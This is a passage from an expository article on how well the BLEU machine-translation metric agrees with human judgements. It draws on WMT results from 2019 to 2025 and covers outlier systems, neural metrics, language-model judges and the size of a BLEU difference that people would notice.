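The approval of tuning has held up least well. Two years later, Chiang and colleagues showed that a system tuned for BLEU could learn to delete a tenth of its input. The warnings about small or poorly measured improvements applied to earlier work too. Some researchers had added grammatical analysis or a component for choosing between a word's meanings, found no gain in BLEU, and concluded that the idea had failed. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended retesting such ideas with human judges. They also expected other automatic metrics of the time to have similar faults to some degree.

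### Outlier systems

By 2019 nearly all WMT entries were neural, and BLEU's correlation with human ratings looked strong again. Mathur and colleagues found that the correlation was partly due to outliers, a few systems far worse than the rest.

To find outliers, they measured how far each system's human score was from the median score. They divided this distance by 1.483 times the median distance across all systems, and removed any system whose result was above 2.5. They worked with medians because a very poor system would distort the mean and standard deviation. The table gives correlations with human ratings before and after this step for BLEU, chrF and ESIM, a neural metric.

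| direction | systems removed | BLEU | chrF | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| English to Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.90 |
| Chinese to English | 2 of 15 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
| Gujarati to English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 0.99 |

For English to German, BLEU seems almost as good as ESIM until the two outliers are removed. These BLEU scores come from SacreBLEU. Another BLEU implementation in the same competition fell from 0.92 to 0.42, so the choice of scoring program can matter more than the choice of metric.

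Removing outliers can also hide a metric's mistakes. For Gujarati, BLEU gave a bad system too high a score, and BLEU's correlation with human judgement rose when that system was removed. Mathur's group therefore recommended reporting the correlation both with and without outliers.

Correlations between metric scores and human judgements are erratic when computed over only four systems. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the judges on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. The organisers of the 2019 metrics task had noticed that correlations often fell towards zero, or below it, when they looked only at the four best systems, and took this as a sign that metrics fail on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues found the same instability among weak systems of similar quality, and concluded that the data were too sparse to tell whether quality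 was the cause.

### Small differences between two systems

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and rarely need a correlation over 20 systems. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared BLEU results with human judgements for each of 1,362 pairs of systems from 2019. They used the bootstrap to test the BLEU differences and a rank test for the human ratings.

When two systems' BLEU scores did not differ significantly, the judges still rated one system significantly higher in about half of the pairs. When the scores differed significantly but by no more than 3 points, the judges found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even when the scores differed by 3 to 5 points, the judges could not separate about a quarter of the pairs. Most published papers reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and in that range a gain in BLEU corresponded to a real improvement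 only about half the time.

A human test can miss a real difference, so some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. Some of the judges were crowd workers, and Freitag and colleagues cite later work showing that crowd ratings are unreliable for high-quality translations. Mathur's group acknowledged that they had treated the human scores as a gold standard despite their shortcomings. But the errors in both directions are too frequent for flawed human scores to explain all of them.

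"Tangled up in BLEU" advised researchers to stop using BLEU, to use chrF, YiSi-1 or ESIM instead, and to support any important conclusion with human evaluation. YiSi-1 compares words using a neural language model's representations of their meaning, so it can recognise synonyms. The alternatives made fewer errors than BLEU, but more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics compared. Agreement between several automatic metrics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

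### BLEU and neural metrics in 2022 and 2023

In the 2022 WMT metrics task, neural metrics agreed with human judges significantly better than metrics that count matching words or characters, and the 2023 task confirmed this. Freitag and colleagues ranked 32 metrics in 2023 by the average of ten measures of agreement with MQM ratings. BLEU came 28th, ahead of a metric that gave each system random scores based on the system's name.

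The table compares BLEU with COMET and with the winner, XCOMET-Ensemble, which combines three larger neural models.

| | BLEU | COMET | XCOMET-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairs of systems in the right order | 0.815 | 0.900 | 0.928 |
| correlation for single segments, English to German | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.695 |
| correlation for single segments, Hebrew to English | 0.220 | 0.401 | 0.556 |
| correlation for single segments, Chinese to English | 0.119 | 0.396 | 0.650 |
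| average of all ten measures | 0.696 | 0.779 | 0.825 |

BLEU comes much closer to the other metrics on whole systems than on single segments, as its designers would have expected. But it still ordered almost one in five pairs of systems wrongly, compared with one in 14 for the best metric.

Some of BLEU's errors came from the references. In Chinese to English, the MQM raters placed the professional reference translation 12th of 16, below GPT-4 and most of the competing systems. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference will favour the wrong systems. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors and needs no reference, was the best metric for ranking systems in that direction, with a correlation of 0.991 compared with 0.734 for BLEU.

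### Translations by language models

BLEU did much better in 2025, when WMT's test data included many translations by large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 ways of scoring the translations in 14 language pairs with references. BLEU came ninth on the average of the two main measures.

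The measure for whole systems is soft pairwise accuracy. A metric scores higher when it puts two systems in the same order as the human raters, with a similar degree of statistical certainty. Guessing would give about 0.5. The other measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same segment on which the metric and the raters agree. The raters mostly used error span annotation, marking the errors and then giving the translation a score from 0 to 100.

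Some entries were trained on automatic metrics or used them to pick their output, so the organisers recalculated the results for whole systems using only entries that were very unlikely to have done either. These were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| evaluator | all systems | mostly language models and public services | single segments, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
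| GPT-4.1, asked to score each translation | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 version, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

COMET's figure rises by 0.06 in the second column because COMET overrates systems that were trained to score well on it, while BLEU's figure hardly changes. On translations mostly by language models and public translation services, BLEU and COMET rank systems equally well, and two language-model judges are clearly better than both.

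The measure for whole systems averages segment scores, which Lavie and colleagues describe as technically incorrect for BLEU. They checked the result with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which uses each metric's own system scores. BLEU's accuracy was 0.767 on that check, compared with 0.770 on the measure that averages segment scores.

The organisers offered several possible reasons why simple metrics did well. They had chosen difficult source texts, segments were whole paragraphs, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before. Longer segments may especially help BLEU, because a paragraph nearly always contains some matching 4-grams. The organisers called the result surprising and asked for further analysis, so it is too early to conclude that BLEU has caught up with neural metrics in general.

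The quality of the reference again affected BLEU's agreement with human judges. The judges ranked the human reference alone at the top in five translation directions, but around the middle in three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German). BLEU's agreement with them was 0.151 lower in those three than in the other five. Several language-model judges that don't use a reference had agreement 0.11 to 0.20 higher in those three. As systems improve, more of them will surpass an ordinary professional reference, and BLEU will then give them lower scores for differing from it.

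BLEU was also poor at finding complete failures. Some systems translated into the wrong script or dialect, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator identified translations that judges had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall, Claude 4 reached 73 per cent and BLEU reached 18 per cent.

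### Where BLEU still has an advantage

The 2025 results also show neural metrics failing in ways that BLEU does not. CometKiwi ranked systems less accurately (0.526) than a test metric that used only the translation, without the source text or a reference (0.572). In other tests from the same evaluation, automatic evaluators could accept fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. They also showed systematic gender bias and agreed poorly with judges for languages with few resources.

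A metric stops being an independent check once developers optimise systems for it. BLEU had this problem when developers used MERT to tune systems to it, and the neural metrics have it now. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose among candidate translations by quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Lavie's group advised developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Few developers now tune for BLEU, so it can serve as a second check alongside the neural metrics.

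BLEU is transparent too. Anyone can trace a score back to the n-grams that matched and, with the translations and the SacreBLEU signature, calculate the same score years later. A company can change or withdraw the language model behind a judge. BLEU also costs almost nothing to run, though this advantage is shrinking. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models, cites WMT's October 2026 findings on automatic evaluation, whose title describes compact open models as competitive quality evaluators.

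Many languages have no well-tested alternative to BLEU. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compares BLEU with blind human ratings of translations into English from Dinka, Tigrinya, Lingala and Hindi by Microsoft's and Google's systems. Over seven samples, the correlation with human ratings was 0.94 for BLEU and 0.97 for chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. With so few points, Fisher's formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.65 to 0.99 for BLEU's correlation. The samples also cover languages with very different amounts of training data, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The results support using BLEU to tell usable translations from unusable ones, which was the purpose of the comparison, more than using it to rank two similar systems.

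In *Machine Translation between English and Syriac*, Sliwa and Hassani (2026) used BLEU in a way that fits the 2006 advice. They built six versions of a phrase-based system and used BLEU to choose among them. The best scored 23.54, and 11 native speakers rated its output at an average of 3.42 out of 5 for adequacy and 3.34 for fluency. The BLEU score came from Bible verses and the ratings from sentences in web articles, so the two figures don't measure the same output. But the ratings, unlike BLEU, show whether speakers found the translations usable.

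BLEU needs a reference translation, which is expensive to produce for a small language. WMT 2025 had no English-to-Maasai references in time for the evaluation, so BLEU could not score that direction.

### How large a difference must be

Researchers have often treated a gain of 0.5 BLEU points as significant and a gain of 2 points as one that people would notice. WMT's organisers tested both beliefs. For every pair of systems, they recorded the difference in BLEU and checked whether the human ratings differed significantly. They then fitted a curve for the chance of a significant difference in human ratings, which can never fall as the BLEU difference grows. From this curve they read off the BLEU difference at which the chance reaches 80 per cent. They did the same for the significance of the BLEU difference itself, which they tested with the bootstrap.

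| data | BLEU difference likely to be significant by the bootstrap | BLEU difference likely to be significant to human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Chinese to English | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| 2023, Hebrew to English | 0.79 | 3.5 |
| 2023, English to German | 1.1 | 11 |
| 2025, 14 language pairs together | 0.87 | 3.0 |

The figure of 11 is the least reliable. When Freitag and colleagues checked the curve by leaving out one system at a time, its precision ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. The 2025 figure comes from far more pairs of systems, and its precision in a similar check was 86 to 92 per cent. But it combines 14 language pairs whose BLEU scores may differ in scale, so the right threshold for any one of them could be higher or lower.

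A gain of 1 point on a normal test set is therefore usually significant by the bootstrap, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer the new system. A gain of 3 points is reasonable evidence in an average case, though the 2019 data suggest that judges would still see no difference in roughly a quarter of cases. Both groups of organisers warn against using these thresholds in place of a significance test or a human evaluation. The figures also come from competitions between many kinds of system. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended using BLEU to compare versions of the same system. A smaller gap may be enough there because the outputs are more alike, but the WMT figures do not test this.
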